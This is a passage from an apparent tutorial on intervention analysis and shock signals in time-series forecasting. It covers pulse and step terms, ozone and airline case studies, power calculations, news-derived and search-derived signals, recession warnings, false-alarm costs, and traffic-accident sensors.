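People often react to an event before it happens. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week of a product, and the government announces in advance the date its tax will rise. Customers stock up, so sales reach 130 in the last week before the increase and fall to 70 in the first week after it.

If the forecaster's indicator begins with the tax rise, the model treats the surge to 130 as ordinary noise. With $\phi = 0.6$, it predicts sales of 118 the following week, so it estimates the tax's first-week effect as −48 when sales are only 30 below normal. Adding a pulse one week earlier, $P_{t+1}$, corrects this by assigning the 30 extra sales to the event.

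Such a lead term works in a forecast only for events whose date is known in advance, such as a tax change or a planned strike. It isn't needed for unexpected events such as landslides, because people don't stock up before them.

### Los Angeles ozone and US air travel

SAS uses the Los Angeles ozone model as a worked example, with monthly averages from 1955 to 1972. It has three event variables. A step begins in 1960, a "summer" flag marks June to October from 1966 onwards, and a "winter" flag marks the other months of those years. The model compares each month with the same month a year earlier:

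$$y_t - y_{t-12} = \omega_1 (S_t - S_{t-12}) + \omega_2\,\text{Summer}_t + \omega_3\,\text{Winter}_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is moving average noise. The estimate for the 1960 step is −1.33, with a standard error of 0.19. Ozone averaged 5.2 in 1955 on the same scale, so the fall is about a quarter of that year's level. In Box and Tiao (1975), in *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality*, the 1960 intervention stands for several events in early 1960 taken jointly. A single indicator cannot separate events that happened at the same time.

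The summer estimate is −0.24 (standard error 0.06). SAS differences the step but not the seasonal flags, so their effects accumulate. Summer ozone falls by 0.24 in 1966 and by another 0.24 each year after that, for a total of about 1.7 by 1972. Box and Tiao explained this kind of build-up for a later emission standard by noting that about twice as many cars would have the required devices in its second year. The winter estimate is −0.08 (standard error 0.05), so the true effect could well be zero.

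Forecasting 1973 requires values of all three variables for each month of that year. The SAS program sets the summer flag to 1 again, which adds a further fall of 0.24 to the forecast. The forecast for August is 3.48, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 5.09. A forecaster who thought the improvement had ended would set the flag to 0 and forecast 3.72.

The air travel example in *Time Series Regression Models* uses the logarithm of monthly US airline passenger-miles from January 1996 to May 2005. Traffic collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then recovered. The effect combines a plain pulse with a decaying one:

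$$m_t = \omega_0 P_t + \frac{\omega_1}{1-\omega_2 B}\,P_t$$

The estimates are $\omega_0 = -0.095$, $\omega_1 = -0.27$ and $\omega_2 = 0.814$, with standard errors of 0.046, 0.044 and 0.098. Because the series is in logarithms, the September effect is a fall of $1 - e^{-0.095-0.27}$, or 31%. The estimated loss is 20% after one month, 7.6% after six months and 2.3% after a year. The noise follows a seasonal ARIMA model, which the textbook initially chose from the data before September 2001.

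These estimates use almost four years of data after the attacks, but the speed of recovery is still uncertain. The central estimate gives a half-life of 3.4 months, and moving $\omega_2$ by one standard error in either direction gives 2.1 or 7.5 months. The choice of shape also matters, because a decaying pulse rules out a permanent loss of passengers. A forecaster in October 2001 had only the September figure and could not tell from it whether traffic would recover.

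### What the term contributes to later forecasts

An intervention term keeps a past shock from distorting the other coefficients. Suppose the railway's series stayed around 100 for 100 weeks, then around 60 for the 100 weeks after the rival line opened, with noise that has a true $\phi$ of 0.6. An AR(1) fitted to all 200 weeks without a step would estimate $\phi$ at about 0.95 and the mean at 80, a level the line has never run at. Its forecast would drift up from 60 to nearly 79 over the following year. With a step, the model recovers the two stable levels and a $\phi$ near 0.6.

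A single odd value can do similar damage. *Time Series Regression Models* simulates 100 observations from a model with one autoregressive and one moving average term, then changes the tenth from −2.13 to 10. The distorted data suggested a model with only an autoregressive term, and the need for a moving average term became clear only once the model included a pulse for the changed value. The effect can be much smaller. In the textbook's carbon dioxide series, accounting for an outlier in September 1998 left the other coefficients almost unchanged.

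The step also stays at 1 over the whole forecast horizon, so every forecast includes the lasting effect $\omega$. A random walk forecast doesn't need the step, since it stays at the new level anyway, but a stationary AR(1) forecast would return to the old mean without it. The seasonal ozone model also needs the step. Without it, a forecast made in January 1960 would have predicted March to December from the 1959 values, which don't reflect the January fall.

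If a flag equals 1 in only one week, the model can choose $\omega$ to fit that week exactly, which has the same result as treating the observation as missing. This is useful after a one-off error or a landslide, because the 60 no longer affects later forecasts. But the forecast of 100 after the landslide comes from the forecaster's decision to set the flag back to 0, not from the data.

If a type of event has never happened, its flag is 0 throughout the history. Every value of the flag's coefficient then fits the data equally well, so the software cannot estimate it. In early 2020 a forecaster could add a column for a national lockdown and fill in its future dates, but would have had no estimate of the lockdown's effect to apply to them.

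Repeated events are more helpful. If the railway has had three one-week strikes that cut traffic by 30, 40 and 50, one flag for all three gives an average effect of about −40. The model assumes every strike has the same effect, so the standard error would be about 2.5 if the noise is as before. The next strike could easily cut traffic by 30 or 50, so an interval that ignores the differences between strikes will be too narrow.

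### How much data an estimate needs

McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, worked out how to calculate the chance of detecting an effect before collecting the data. This chance is the power of the test. It depends on the size of the effect relative to its standard error, and the standard error depends only on the noise model and the number of periods before and after the event. For a one-sided test at the 5% level,

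$$\text{Power} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{\omega}{\text{s.e.}(\hat\omega)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Researchers used a power calculation to plan a study of whether late-night road deaths rose after Ontario moved bar closing time from 1 a.m. to 2 a.m. on 1 May 1996. The monthly records were expensive to assemble. If the errors have an autoregressive coefficient of $\phi = 0.5$ and the true effect is a lasting rise of one standard deviation, 60 months of data give a 76.3% chance of detecting it. With 84 months the chance is 86.7%, which persuaded the funder that the extra data were worth paying for.

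For the railway, if the normal level is well known from years of earlier data, these formulas give the step a standard error of 5 after one week and 2.2 after 26 weeks. A fall of 40 is therefore obvious in the first week, but a lasting change of 5 takes about 60 weeks to detect with 90% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

More observations after an event do not always make its effect easier to detect. McLeod and Vingilis compared two models that fit a series of chemical concentrations about equally well, one with a stable mean and one that wanders. With five observations after the event, the power to detect a lasting change of 0.6 is about 75% under both models. With 50, it rises to 92.5% under the stable model but only to 75.6% under the wandering one, where later observations add almost nothing, as with random walk errors.

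Collecting more data after a pulse does not make the estimate of its effect precise. In the railway example, the standard error stays at about 4.3 however long the record becomes, because only the event week and its neighbours carry information about the effect. Gradual effects can also be harder to measure than plain steps. In one of McLeod and Vingilis's cases with strongly persistent noise ($\phi = 0.9$), the power to detect the long-run change was 19.9% when the model also had to estimate how gradual the change was, compared with a predicted 97.2% for a plain step of the same final size.

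### Using a history-only forecast to evaluate an event

Analysts often use intervention methods to estimate what an event did rather than to predict what comes next. They fit a model to the data before the event, forecast the period after it and subtract the forecast from the observed values. The forecast represents what would have happened without the event. A model that uses only the series' history suits this purpose because it has no information about the event. CausalPy's *Bayesian Interrupted Time Series*, a guide to a Python library, describes this procedure.

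*Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality* contains an early example. Box and Tiao fitted a model to 180 months of ozone data from Azusa, California, up to December 1970, just before new emission standards took effect. Most of the next 24 monthly values fell below the model's forecasts. To check whether this was chance, they summed the squared one-step errors and divided by the noise variance. If nothing had changed, the result should average 24. It was 36.01, close to the 5% threshold.

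That overall test is less sensitive because it does not specify how the series might have changed. Box and Tiao then tested particular shapes. They estimated a lasting change in level at −0.90, which accounted for 13.7 of the 36. A summer-only fall, twice as large in the second year as in the first, accounted for 17.0 and left nothing unusual in the remaining errors. McLeod and Vingilis confirmed that the overall test can have much less power than a test for the right shape.

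The estimated effect is only as accurate as the no-event path. The medical review *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (2024) states the main assumption, which is that the earlier trend would have continued unchanged without the intervention. If a recession began in the same month as the event, subtracting the no-event path would attribute the recession's effect to the event as well.

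Brodersen, a statistician at Google, and his colleagues tried to make the no-event path less dependent on the series' own past. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, introduced the R package CausalImpact, which uses control series that the event did not affect, such as sales in other regions. In its simplest form the model is

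$$y_t = \mu_t + \beta^\top x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is a slowly wandering level, $x_t$ holds the control series and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are noise. The package estimates the model from the period before the event. It then predicts the no-event path using the values that the control series actually took afterwards. The difference between the observed series and this path is the estimated effect in each period, with an interval that widens over time.

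The researchers tested CausalImpact on a six-week advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 US market areas, chosen at random within pairs of areas with similar sales. With the untreated areas as controls, it estimated 88,400 extra clicks on the advertiser's website, an increase of 22% (interval 13% to 30%). A conventional analysis of the randomised experiment gave 84,700. When the researchers replaced the untreated areas with search volumes for related keywords as controls, the estimate was 85,900. The method found no significant effect in the areas without advertising, as it should.

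This is strong evidence for one campaign with good controls. In the same paper's simulations, the method missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time, and its errors grew as the period after the event lengthened. They grew much faster when the variability of the underlying process tripled 90 days into the campaign. The result is also biased if the event affects the controls. For example, if advertising in the United States raises sales in Canada, using Canada as a control makes the campaign look less effective than it was.

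A forecaster cannot use CausalImpact in this form, because on the day the campaign starts nobody knows the later clicks in the control areas. The forecaster also has to predict the series with the event, whereas an evaluator has already observed that series and needs to estimate what it would have been without the event.

A term that describes a past effect well can be a poor basis for a forecast. The tutorial *Intervention Analysis* examines an Australian rule that, from January 2014, barred refills on new prescriptions for a low-dose tablet of quetiapine, an antipsychotic drug. It estimates an immediate fall of 3,285 dispensings a month and a ramp that lowers the monthly total by a further 1,397 each month. In December, pharmacies dispensed 18,450 prescriptions, against 37,792 in the forecast without the rule. The tutorial limits these findings to the 12 months studied. If the ramp continued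 and the forecast without the rule kept growing at its 2014 rate, predicted dispensings would reach zero about a year and a half after December and then turn negative.

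## Turning news and search data into a shock signal

In the examples so far, the forecaster knew about the event and filled in its column of numbers by hand. That works for one railway line, but not for a bank that follows the debts of 42 governments. It also doesn't suit events with no single date, such as growing tension between two countries. A shock signal replaces the hand-filled column with numbers that software calculates from news reports, web searches or other data. These numbers indicate that something has happened and, ideally, how strong it is.

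### From a report to a number

Suppose a newspaper prints "A landslide closed the coast line on Tuesday, and repairs will take a week." Software first turns this into a record with a type (closure), a place (the coast line), a date (Tuesday) and a strength (one week). The forecaster then counts the records for each area and period, or scores the text of the reports. Ten closures in a month may be normal in one country and a crisis in another, so the forecaster next compares each result with the area's usual level. Finally, each value needs a time stamp showing when a forecaster could first have had it, so if the newspaper came out on Wednesday, the signal starts on Wednesday.

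Many researchers start from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, a free archive of events that software extracts from news around the world. It records how many times news outlets mention each event and scores the event on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile types of event to +10 for the most cooperative. The score depends only on the type of event, so a protest by fifty people and one by fifty thousand get the same value.

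A second GDELT database, the Global Knowledge Graph, scores the tone of whole articles as the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words (Klimin, 2026, *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*). A 200-word article with four positive and ten negative words has a tone of 2 − 5 = −3.

Researchers turn article counts and tone into indices. Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026), in *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk*, measure economic policy uncertainty as the share of the day's articles that contain certain keywords. For geopolitical risk, they multiply the tone of the relevant articles by the amount of coverage and reverse the sign. When the tone is negative, the index rises if coverage grows or the tone worsens.

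### One pipeline in full

*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk that an organisation will suffer a reported cyber incident in the next 30 days. A language model converts news articles and podcast transcripts about the organisation and its country into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns those into a risk score. GDELT supplies a separate signal for the country.

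For each country and month, the researchers extract seven indicators from GDELT: total mentions, total events, average tone, the Goldstein score, and the numbers of material conflict, protest and cooperation events. They compare each indicator $x_t$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ over the previous 30 months, then squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \bar{x}_{t-30:t-1}}{s_{t-30:t-1}}, \qquad \text{signal}_t = \tanh(z_t)$$

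The baseline leaves out the current month so that a spike doesn't raise the level it is measured against. The 30-month window is a compromise, since short windows mostly reflect noise and long ones dilute real changes. The tanh function limits the influence of extreme values, which can come from reporting faults.

Suppose a country normally has 20 reports of rail disruption a month, with a standard deviation of 5. A month with 32 reports has $z = 2.4$ and a signal of 0.98. A month with 80 reports has $z = 12$ and a signal of 1.00. The bound protects the model from a faulty count, but it also removes almost all the difference between a bad month and a disaster, which a forecaster needs to predict the size of the effect.

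The signal also fades while the event continues. If reports stay at 80 a month, the second month's baseline includes one month at 80, and $z$ falls from 12 to about 5. After a year it is about 1.2, and after 30 months it is zero. The signal marks a change in the news, unlike a step, which would stay at 1.

A language model takes text as input, so Fesenko and colleagues also convert each z-score into one of five phrases, from "unusually low" ($z \le -1$) to "unusually high" ($z \ge 1$), and add a note on the recent trend. If the counts followed a normal distribution, about two months a year would be labeled "unusually high" even if nothing unusual had happened.

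The model's text prompt included only three of the seven indicators: material conflict events, total events and total mentions. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen victim above a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. With only the news articles and podcasts, the model reached 71.4%. Adding the GDELT phrases raised this to 72.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The counts may add little because the articles already contain much of the same information.

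Combining the news and GDELT text with measurements of each organisation's computer network gave 81.3%, against 77.5% for the network measurements alone. However, the measurements of badly configured systems came from December 2024, and the test covered incidents from 2024 and 2025, so for most of the 2024 incidents those measurements were taken after the forecast date.

### Counts that change for the wrong reason

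In news data, an agency story printed in fifty newspapers can look like fifty separate events. When Klimin downloaded a large sample of English articles listed in GDELT, 16% of the 231,079 usable texts were exact or near copies of others. He cites an assessment of GDELT's event database that found about 55% accuracy across key fields and about 20% redundancy. In another evaluation he cites, only 21% of the records with working links matched the type of event the evaluators were studying.

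Counts also depend on press attention. A growing archive will contain more reports of everything, so Ortiz and colleagues divide by total news volume. But a war elsewhere can then displace railway news and lower its share while railway closures continue. Large organisations get more coverage than small ones, so Fesenko and colleagues expect their forecasts to be less reliable for victims that get little coverage.

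The choice of newspapers also matters. Ortiz and colleagues use local-language media, citing earlier research on Russia. Rises in geopolitical risk measured from Russian-language newspapers had significant adverse effects on the Russian economy in that research, but rises measured from English-language sources did not.

Klimin reports a gap in GDELT's published files from 14 June to 1 July 2025, with no known cause. In the railway example, 13 days of normal news would give June a count of about 8.7 and a z-score of −2.3, so the pipeline would label an ordinary month "unusually low". A forecaster can avoid this by checking the number of files received before calculating the signal.

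GDELT does not publish the software that assigns the tone scores. Klimin wrote an open-source reconstruction and compared its scores with the archived ones for 193,550 English articles. The two differed by 1.79 points on average, and the standard deviation of the archived scores was 3.89. They agreed on whether an article was negative, neutral or positive in 70.5% of cases.

Part of the disagreement comes from web pages that changed after GDELT processed them. For articles with a matching title and a length within 10%, the difference fell to 1.47. These figures measure how well an outsider can reproduce the scores, not their accuracy. The errors partly cancel, leaving an average bias of 0.22 points, so a country's monthly average tone is safer to use than a single article's.

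A signal from public text can also be manipulated, since anyone who knows the method could plant misleading articles. Fesenko and colleagues tested a defence that used only articles from the 10,000 most popular websites, and the AUC fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

### Dates and hindsight

Leakage happens when a test uses information that a forecaster would not have had at the forecast origin. This is an easy mistake to make with text data. If an analyst files Wednesday's report under Tuesday, the day of the landslide, the test gives the model news of the closure a day early.

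The dates of the events to be forecast can be wrong as well. Fesenko and colleagues used an incident database in which some records gave the date a news article was published instead of the earlier date of the attack. A model's inputs could then have included reports of the attack it was meant to predict. The researchers used a second database to correct 4,700 dates, 30% of the total. The median correction was 25 days, nearly the whole 30-day forecast window. In a manual check of 48 records, the share of correct dates rose from 77.1% to 91.7%, so some of this leakage probably remains.

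A further risk with a language model is that its training data may describe the test events. Fesenko and colleagues used a model whose training data ended in September 2022 and tested it only on incidents from 2024 and 2025. They also trained the classifier only on outcomes that had occurred by the training date.

Smoothing can cause a less obvious leak between training and test data. Ortiz and colleagues replace each daily value with a weighted average of the last 28 days. Two neighbouring averages share 27 days of data, so a training example from the day before the test period would share most of its data with the first test value. To prevent this, the researchers leave out 28 days around each split.

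News archives change over time, which makes it hard to test a signal fairly years later. In October 2026, Klimin tried to download 577,221 articles that GDELT had processed between 2020 and 2025, and 54% failed his retrieval and text checks. A signal rebuilt from today's web pages would differ from the one a forecaster could have built at the time. The dependable solution is to save each day's data as they arrive. Economists already keep dated copies of official statistics, called vintages.

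A news index can contain hindsight even if every article in its archive is correctly dated. The newspaper articles of 2001 were available in 2001, but researchers chose the keywords and scoring rules for most news indices many years later, when they knew which periods had turned out badly. This problem affects a test of US recession forecasts in which economists at the San Francisco Fed used three text indices. They repeated the test without the indices to check the effect.

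### Google searches and their drift

People may search for "flu symptoms" days before any hospital reports a case. Google Trends publishes the popularity of search terms since 2004 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak in the period requested. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) describes several ways these numbers mislead.

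A zero in Google's search data means that searches fell below a secret privacy threshold, not that nobody searched. Google also calculates its figures from a random sample of searches that it redraws every day, so the same request gives different histories on different days. This error is largest for rare terms and small regions. Changes to Google's methods in 2011, 2016 and 2022 altered the data, and figures from before and after January 2022 are not directly comparable. Another change appeared in early 2024, when the share of zeros for the same 161 terms in 52 locations rose from 64% on 11 February to 84% two weeks later.

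The scaling also means that scores from different downloads may not be comparable. Suppose a week scores 50, and a crisis then pushes searches to four times the previous peak. A new download that includes the crisis gives the same week a score of about 12. A forecaster who joins the old download to the new one will see a fall in interest that never happened.

Djorno and colleagues repair the data in three steps:

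1. They group search terms whose histories move together and ask Google for the combined volume, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros separately. The combined request had 40%.
2. They smooth the noisy series with a curve fitted only to a moving window of past values. Several earlier methods smoothed the whole series at once, which lets later weeks influence earlier ones.
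3. They remove long-term trends, which may reflect changes at Google rather than changes in public interest, and estimate those trends from the training period alone.

To test the repair, they forecast weekly flu admissions to US hospitals one week ahead, from October 2022 to April 2024, with an ARIMAX(1,1,1) model:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \sum_k \beta_k x_{t,k}$$

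where $\Delta y_t$ is the weekly change in admissions and $x_{t,k}$ are the search series. This is the ARMAX form, with the inputs added directly to the equation for the changes. A week of heavy searching therefore predicts a rise in admissions, not merely a high level, which suits the growth phase of an epidemic. Admissions data arrive a week late and search data at once, so the searches offer a real head start.

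The table gives the mean squared error of each version divided by that of an ARIMA(1,1,1) without search data. A value below 1 is an improvement.

| Search data | United States | Average over states |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Adding raw search data made the forecasts worse. The model could take up to 35 search series and had only 104 weeks of data to estimate their coefficients, so it could easily fit noise. Grouping the search data accounted for most of the improvement in the national forecasts. A squared-error ratio of 0.42 means the typical error fell by about a third.

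The repaired data helped in 88% of the states. The national result is less certain because it comes from only 80 weeks and two flu seasons. The difference from the plain ARIMA model was significant in one statistical test ($p = 0.044$) but not in another ($p = 0.37$). Flu also returns every winter, so the model had earlier epidemics to learn from, while a forecaster facing a new kind of event would have no such history.

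### Bird flu and fading interest

Bird flu outbreaks are less regular. Soltani, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Social Media and Google Trends to Identify Waves of Avian Influenza*, collected about 2 million posts from the social network X. They used a small language model to discard jokes, advertisements and other irrelevant posts. About 210,000 posts with a location remained. They then forecast weekly reported cases worldwide with a SARIMAX model, an ARIMA model with seasonal terms and exogenous variables.

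They scored the forecasts by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average of the test weeks.

| Inputs | Same week | Three weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Case history only | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| With X posts | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| With Google searches | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| With both | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The strong results in the right-hand column come from only 13 test weeks. The researchers tried several delays and found that three weeks scored best on those same weeks, which favours a delay that did well by chance. Elsewhere in their study, worldwide posts correlated best with cases only one week later. The very small $p$-values come from running each model 30 times with different starting values, so they show how stable the software is, not how reliable the signal would be in another outbreak.

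Soltani and colleagues also do not say whether they made all 13 forecasts from one origin. If they did, posts from three weeks earlier would have been available for only the first three forecasts, and same-week posts for none.

The link between online activity and cases also weakened over time. In Canada, the correlation with X posts was 0.67 in the first wave of 2022 and 0.44 in the second. In the third it was 0.32 and not statistically significant, but that wave had only 746 cases. In the United States it fell from 0.46 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that people post and search less once the disease is familiar. If so, a coefficient estimated in the first wave would predict too few cases in the second.

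### Sovereign risk and the need for interactions

The signal may also matter only under certain conditions. Ortiz and colleagues forecast sovereign credit default swap spreads, the price of insurance against a government's default, one day ahead for 42 countries. Their benchmark used the US two-year interest rate and the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market. They then added six news indices built from GDELT and compared 15 kinds of model on data from February 2021 to July 2025.

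| Model | RMSE, markets only | RMSE, markets and news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.09 | 1.03 | −5.7% |
| Elastic net (a linear model that shrinks weak coefficients) | 1.04 | 0.95 | −8.8% |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.82 | −17.1% |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.98 | 0.80 | −18.5% |

Adding news data reduced the RMSE of every model, by 4% to 9% for linear models and 14% to 19% for tree-based models. Trees can learn that an input matters only when another input is high. In the fitted model, policy uncertainty had little effect in calm markets and a much larger one when the VIX was high.

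A linear regression without an interaction term averages out effects that depend on market conditions. Suppose bad news raises a spread by 10 points in tense markets and by nothing in calm ones, and one day in five is tense. The regression estimates an effect of about 2 points on every day, which is 8 too low on tense days. A forecaster can add the interaction to an ARIMAX model as the product of the news and market-tension inputs, but has to know which inputs to multiply.

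The size of the gain depends on the benchmark, which is weak. The researchers scaled each country's spread to a standard deviation of 1, so always forecasting the average would give an RMSE of about 1 over the whole period. None of the 15 models compared used the spread's own past values. Ortiz and colleagues report that a simple AR(1) did worse than the market variables, but they do not test whether news improves a model that has both past spreads and market variables.

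### Surveys, news and recessions

*Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter test by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They estimated the risk of a US recession every month from August 1999 to May 2026, using official statistics as they stood in that month, before later revisions. Their "hard" data were more than 100 economic and financial series. Their "soft" data were six measures from a University of Michigan survey of households and three text indices, which cover policy uncertainty in newspapers, the tone of economic news and the tone of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's report on regional conditions.

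A forecast counted as a warning if it put the risk of a recession within six months at 25% or more. The results cover 316 months, 43 of which had a recession within the following six months.

| | Soft data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 23 | 17 |
| Missed | 20 | 26 |
| False alarms | 64 | 17 |
| Share of warnings that were right (precision) | 26% | 50% |
| Share of recession months caught (recall) | 53% | 40% |

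The 43 months come from only three recessions, so one more could change these percentages a lot. Neither model signaled the 2020 recession in advance, but it was caused by a pandemic and could not have been predicted from survey data.

Combining soft and hard data in one model often reduced the false alarms. In March 2003, around the start of the Iraq War, the soft-data model gave a 70% risk of recession, the hard-data model 5% and the combined model 27%, and no recession followed. In September 2007, the two separate models gave 25% and 21%, but the combined model gave 88%, and the recession began within months. At horizons of one to six months, the combined model had the best balance of precision and recall. At twelve months, it did worse than either model alone by the same measure and threshold.

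Most of the short-term gain came from the survey. The next table uses a score that summarises precision and recall over all possible warning thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

| Inputs | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard data only | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Hard data and survey | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Hard data and text indices | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Hard data, survey and text indices | 0.77 | 0.38 |

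One month ahead, adding the text indices to the hard data alone did not improve forecasts, and adding them to the hard data and survey together helped very little. The indices did help at twelve months, but that gain may come partly from hindsight, because researchers built them long after many of the articles appeared. The survey result does not depend on the indices.

### The cost of a false alarm

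A forecaster has to decide how far to move the forecast when the signal is often wrong. Suppose a news signal suggests a closure that would remove 40,000 of the railway's usual 100,000 weekly passengers, and past signals of this kind were right 30% of the time. The table gives the squared errors, in (thousands of passengers)², leaving out ordinary noise.

| Adjustment | Closure is real (30%) | False alarm (70%) | Expected squared error |
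|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 0 | 480 |
| Full (−40) | 0 | 1,600 | 1,120 |
| Scaled by 0.3 (−12) | 784 | 144 | 336 |

Believing the signal completely more than doubles the expected error compared with ignoring it. The best forecast by this measure is 88. In general, if the effect has size $E$ and the signal is right with probability $p$, an adjustment of size $a$ has the expected squared error

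$$p\,(E-a)^2 + (1-p)\,a^2$$

If the signal is right with probability $p$ and a real event shifts the series by $E$, the expected squared error from adjusting the forecast by $a$ is smallest at $a = pE$, where it equals $p(1-p)E^2$. Full adjustment ($a = E$) beats no adjustment ($a = 0$) only if the signal is right more than half the time.

The best adjustment depends on the error measure. The expected absolute error is 12 with no adjustment, 16.8 with the scaled adjustment and 28 with the full one. A forecaster scored on MAE should therefore ignore any signal that is right less than half the time, even though the same signal improves the RMSE.

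Missed events count as well. Suppose the railway had 316 weeks with the same numbers of hits, misses and false alarms as the recession models, and each real event removed 40,000 passengers. The expected squared errors per week would be:

| Signal with the record of | Ignored | Full adjustment | Adjustment scaled by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft data | 218 | 425 | 187 |
| Hard data | 218 | 218 | 175 |

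With full adjustment, the hard-data signal provides no net benefit because its 17 false alarms cancel out its 17 correct warnings, and the soft-data signal nearly doubles the error. With scaling, both signals help, though the soft-data signal is slightly less useful by this measure despite catching more events.

Squared error does not reflect the costs of some decisions. If replacement buses cost £10,000 to book and an unprepared closure costs £50,000, booking is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a closure is above 20%. A signal that is right 30% of the time is therefore worth acting on, even if it barely changes the published forecast.

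The 30% is an estimate. If it comes from three correct signals out of ten, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 65%. The scaled adjustment of −12 is still better than no adjustment across much of that range, because the signal only has to be right more than 15% of the time.

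## Detecting shocks from sensor readings and forecast errors

News signals appear only after somebody writes about an event, but road detectors, river gauges and a forecaster's recent errors can reveal a shock without news coverage. A sensor that measures the cause can give warning before the target series moves, while forecast errors grow only after the shock has reached the data.

### Lead time, delay and sampling

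The lead time is the interval between when the cause starts and when the target series responds. A forecaster never gets all of it, because readings take time to arrive and sensors report only at intervals, such as every 15 minutes.

Suppose heavy rain floods a road an hour after it starts. A gauge reports every 15 minutes, and each reading takes 10 minutes to reach the forecaster. The first reading after the rain starts comes 7.5 minutes later on average, so the forecaster has 60 − 10 − 7.5, or about 42 minutes of warning. Averaging the last five readings reduces noise but adds a lag of two readings, or 30 minutes, which leaves about 12 minutes.

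Noisy sensor readings often need some smoothing. Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues (2026), in *CASTANET*, forecast queues on Tokyo's roads from measurements taken every 50 seconds. They found these measurements too noisy, so they converted them to five-minute values and smoothed the result.

### Road accidents

An accident can block a lane at once, but the queue takes time to form and reach the next detector upstream. *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its forecasting task around this delay. It uses 2023 data from 2,007 freeway sensors in three Californian counties to forecast the next hour from the previous one, in five-minute steps. The model also receives a record of any incident in the latest step, such as a crash, a breakdown or debris on the road.

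Their network includes a term for the incident's fading effect. Its weight after $\tau$ steps is

$$\omega_\tau = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 1$, the weight is 0.61 after five minutes, 0.14 after ten and 0.01 after fifteen. Any effect that lasts longer has to come from the rest of the network, which also receives the incident record. Removing the incident's type and description raised the mean absolute error by 1% to 4%, depending on the county. This increase understates the value of the incident record, because the reduced model still had the incident's location.

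Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, tested the whole accident record by running one network with and without it on 1,843 Tokyo expressway links and two groups of Californian sensors. The Tokyo forecasts reach one hour ahead and the Californian ones three hours. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is comparable only within a row.

| Area and conditions | With accident records | Without | Change |
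|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, normal | 6.37 | 6.39 | −0.3% |
| Tokyo, accident | 8.98 | 10.97 | −18% |
| San Diego, normal | 16.75 | 16.81 | −0.4% |
| San Diego, accident | 22.36 | 23.27 | −4% |
| Bay Area, normal | 19.82 | 19.87 | −0.3% |
| Bay Area, accident | 26.95 | 28.17 | −4% |

The records improve the forecasts during accidents and make almost no difference otherwise. Even with them, the forecast error for Tokyo is 41% higher in accident periods than in normal ones.

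How much of this gain an operator would get depends on how quickly incidents are reported. Fan and colleagues assign each incident to the five-minute window in which it occurred. If the control room hears of a crash ten minutes later, the model in the test receives the news two windows earlier than it could in practice. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models for Forecasting the Impact* (2025) describes a stricter test on accidents in the San Francisco Bay Area, which uses only the highway patrol messages logged up to the moment of prediction.

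Accidents are also so rare that they barely affect the average error over all forecasts. In Kitahara and colleagues' data, from 2,032 road segments, accidents occurred in 0.01% of samples. The model's RMSE for queue length was 42 metres overall but 160 metres for forecasts made at the time and place of an accident. Perfect forecasts for every accident case would still have left the overall RMSE at about 42 metres.

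An accident flag has the same weakness as the lockdown flag that stood partly for a surge in cases. Accidents are more common in some traffic conditions than in others. Kitahara and colleagues trained a network to recognise accidents from recent traffic and earlier accident records, and it reached an AUC of 0.84. A model may therefore attribute to an accident a queue that would have formed anyway. To counter this, they trained the part of their network that summarises recent traffic to contain as little information as possible about whether an accident is under way. The RMSE after accidents was 10% lower than in a version that reweighted the data instead, although both results varied widely across the five overlapping datasets. All the models compared received the same flags, so the study does not measure how much the flags improve the forecasts.

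### Meals and insulin

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, which takes a reading under the skin every few minutes. Commercial insulin pumps use glucose forecasts to adjust the dose automatically, as *GlucoAgent* (2026) explains. Meals raise glucose and insulin lowers it, both over several hours, so adding a record of either should improve a forecast based only on past glucose.

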